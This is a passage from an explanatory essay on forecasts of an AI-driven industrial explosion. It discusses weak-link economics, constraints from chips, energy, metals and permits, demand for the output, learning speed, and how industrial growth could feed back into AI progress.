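So a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't necessarily prevent very fast growth, but one rare skill that nothing can replace might.

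Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti largely about whether machines will be able to do everything, and how soon. Binder assumes they can from the start, while Jones and Tonetti calculate how long it will take. They also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast national income, which includes services such as childcare and live music. These services can hold back growth in national income, but factories don't need them to make lathes.

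Past automation may be a poor guide to AI that can learn new jobs by itself. Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation only indirectly, by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and they warn that their numbers may change. Their earlier draft, from January 2026, estimated that the acceleration would make output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to their different views on weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner.

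Weak links might also make AI more dangerous. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that if every link is essential, an attacker has to break only one. AI could therefore do great damage to an economy long before it could produce fast growth.

### Chips, energy and permits

Readers of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised chip production as a likely bottleneck. One, commenting on the first part, doubted that money alone could rapidly expand an industry with such complexity and long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, so even very expensive chips wouldn't slow its growth much. He also admitted that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by including chips in a larger industry.

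The commenter seems to have the better argument about the early years. Input-output tables record what chipmakers buy, and the calculation assumes that buying twice as much of everything produces twice as many chips. But a shortage of even a small item in the national accounts, such as ASML's machines, can stop production if nobody else can supply it. Another reader suggested a partial solution: using older kinds of chip that more factories can make. This would help if robots and AI could run on them at a reasonable cost.

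Energy is a slower but better understood limit. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates that today's solar plants take about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace themselves, counting everything that goes into making them. An automated economy running on them would double every 17 months, compared with seven months on today's energy mix. The first part of his series assumes only four hours of battery storage, which he later agreed is not enough.

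Binder thinks solar power could eventually expand far faster. Panels that had to last only one year could be so thin and light that a complete system, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Even with construction delays, energy supply could then double in a little over two weeks. This relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on robots that keep replacing the panels. He suspects that by then the supply of complicated products such as chips and robots would limit growth more than the supply of energy.

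Metals look like less of a problem, because mining is only about 1% of output. If the economy were ten times its present size, copper miners would dig ore with about 0.15% copper, a third of today's grade. Below roughly 0.1%, extracting copper might take at least 100 times as much energy. But aluminium, which is extremely common, can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

Binder's faster estimates leave out permit delays. They also include only the three months it takes to make a large transformer, although customers may currently wait years for one. A long wait for each new factory would slow growth throughout, not just delay its start, because every doubling requires more factories. In the simplified economy above, lengthening the delay from half a year to three years raises the doubling time from one year to two. These models can't predict whether governments would block the factories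 altogether, which depends on politics.

### Who would buy the output?

One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Growth could continue for some time before demand ran short. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. People would also have to be able to pay, and those who had lost their jobs to robots might have little money unless governments or the robots' owners gave them some.

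Companies can also buy machines from each other. In a fast-growing economy, most of the output would be factories, power stations and equipment for more factories. Private investors usually fund these only if they expect demand for the final products. Governments in an arms race don't need that demand, and another reader pointed out that there is no natural limit to how much they can spend. The most extreme growth therefore seems more likely to come from military competition than from consumers.

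High consumption alone wouldn't prevent fast growth. In Binder's model of the transition, even if people consumed 80% of the economy's output, utilities would double in less than six years, before counting construction delays.

### Can learning keep up?

Binder's yearly doubling relies on today's production methods, so it doesn't require new inventions once suitable robots exist. The six-year calculation depends on continued invention, because the growth rate doubles only if engineers keep finding ways to cut costs.

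Historical cost reductions may not carry over to such a short period. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 70 years to double three times, which gives engineers decades to see which machines break and try something else. In the six-year example, the first three doublings take three years and the third set of three takes nine months. If each test of a new design takes a month and depends on the result of the last, engineers can run 36 rounds of tests during the first set but only nine during the third.

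Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the number of rounds without eliminating them. Smaller machines might help too. One of Binder's readers, an engineer, estimated that most industrial processes run about five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size, which lowered his own estimate of the doubling time to five weeks. But someone would first have to design and test the smaller machines. Some acceleration seems reasonable to expect, but for the growth rate to keep doubling on schedule for six years, learning would have to speed up as fast as production.

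### How more industry would speed up AI

An expanding industry could give AI developers more chips, electricity and equipment for experiments. The extra chips could speed up software progress considerably. On Davidson's rough assumption that labour and computing power contribute equally to this progress, doubling the computing power for experiments makes it about 1.4 times as fast. But once AI does the research, the researchers run on chips as well. Twice as many chips could then support twice as many researchers and experiments, which would double the pace, at least until discoveries became harder to make.

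This loop is slow because each round involves construction. A typical factory takes a year or two to build, and a chip factory then needs more time before it works properly. The first chips take another three months to make, and someone has to install them in a data centre before developers can train a new model on them. A better algorithm, by contrast, can run on existing chips as soon as a researcher has tested it. Davidson and Hadshar also note that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. They therefore expect the industrial explosion to start later than rapid progress in AI software and to move more slowly at first.

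AI developers could expand faster than the economy as a whole. Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, so their owners could outbid other customers for power even while total supply was growing slowly. Outbidding other buyers for advanced chips would be harder, because AI already uses much of the supply.

The industrial loop could become more important later. If software progress stalled for lack of computing power, new chip factories could restart it. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. Copying a working factory is a more dependable way to increase output than relying on the next discovery to be as useful as the last.

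More machines would also carry out more physical experiments, which could help AI learn skills it can't learn in data centres. Millions of robots would produce far more experience than today's fleets, but developers could train AI on it only if the robots' owners let them.
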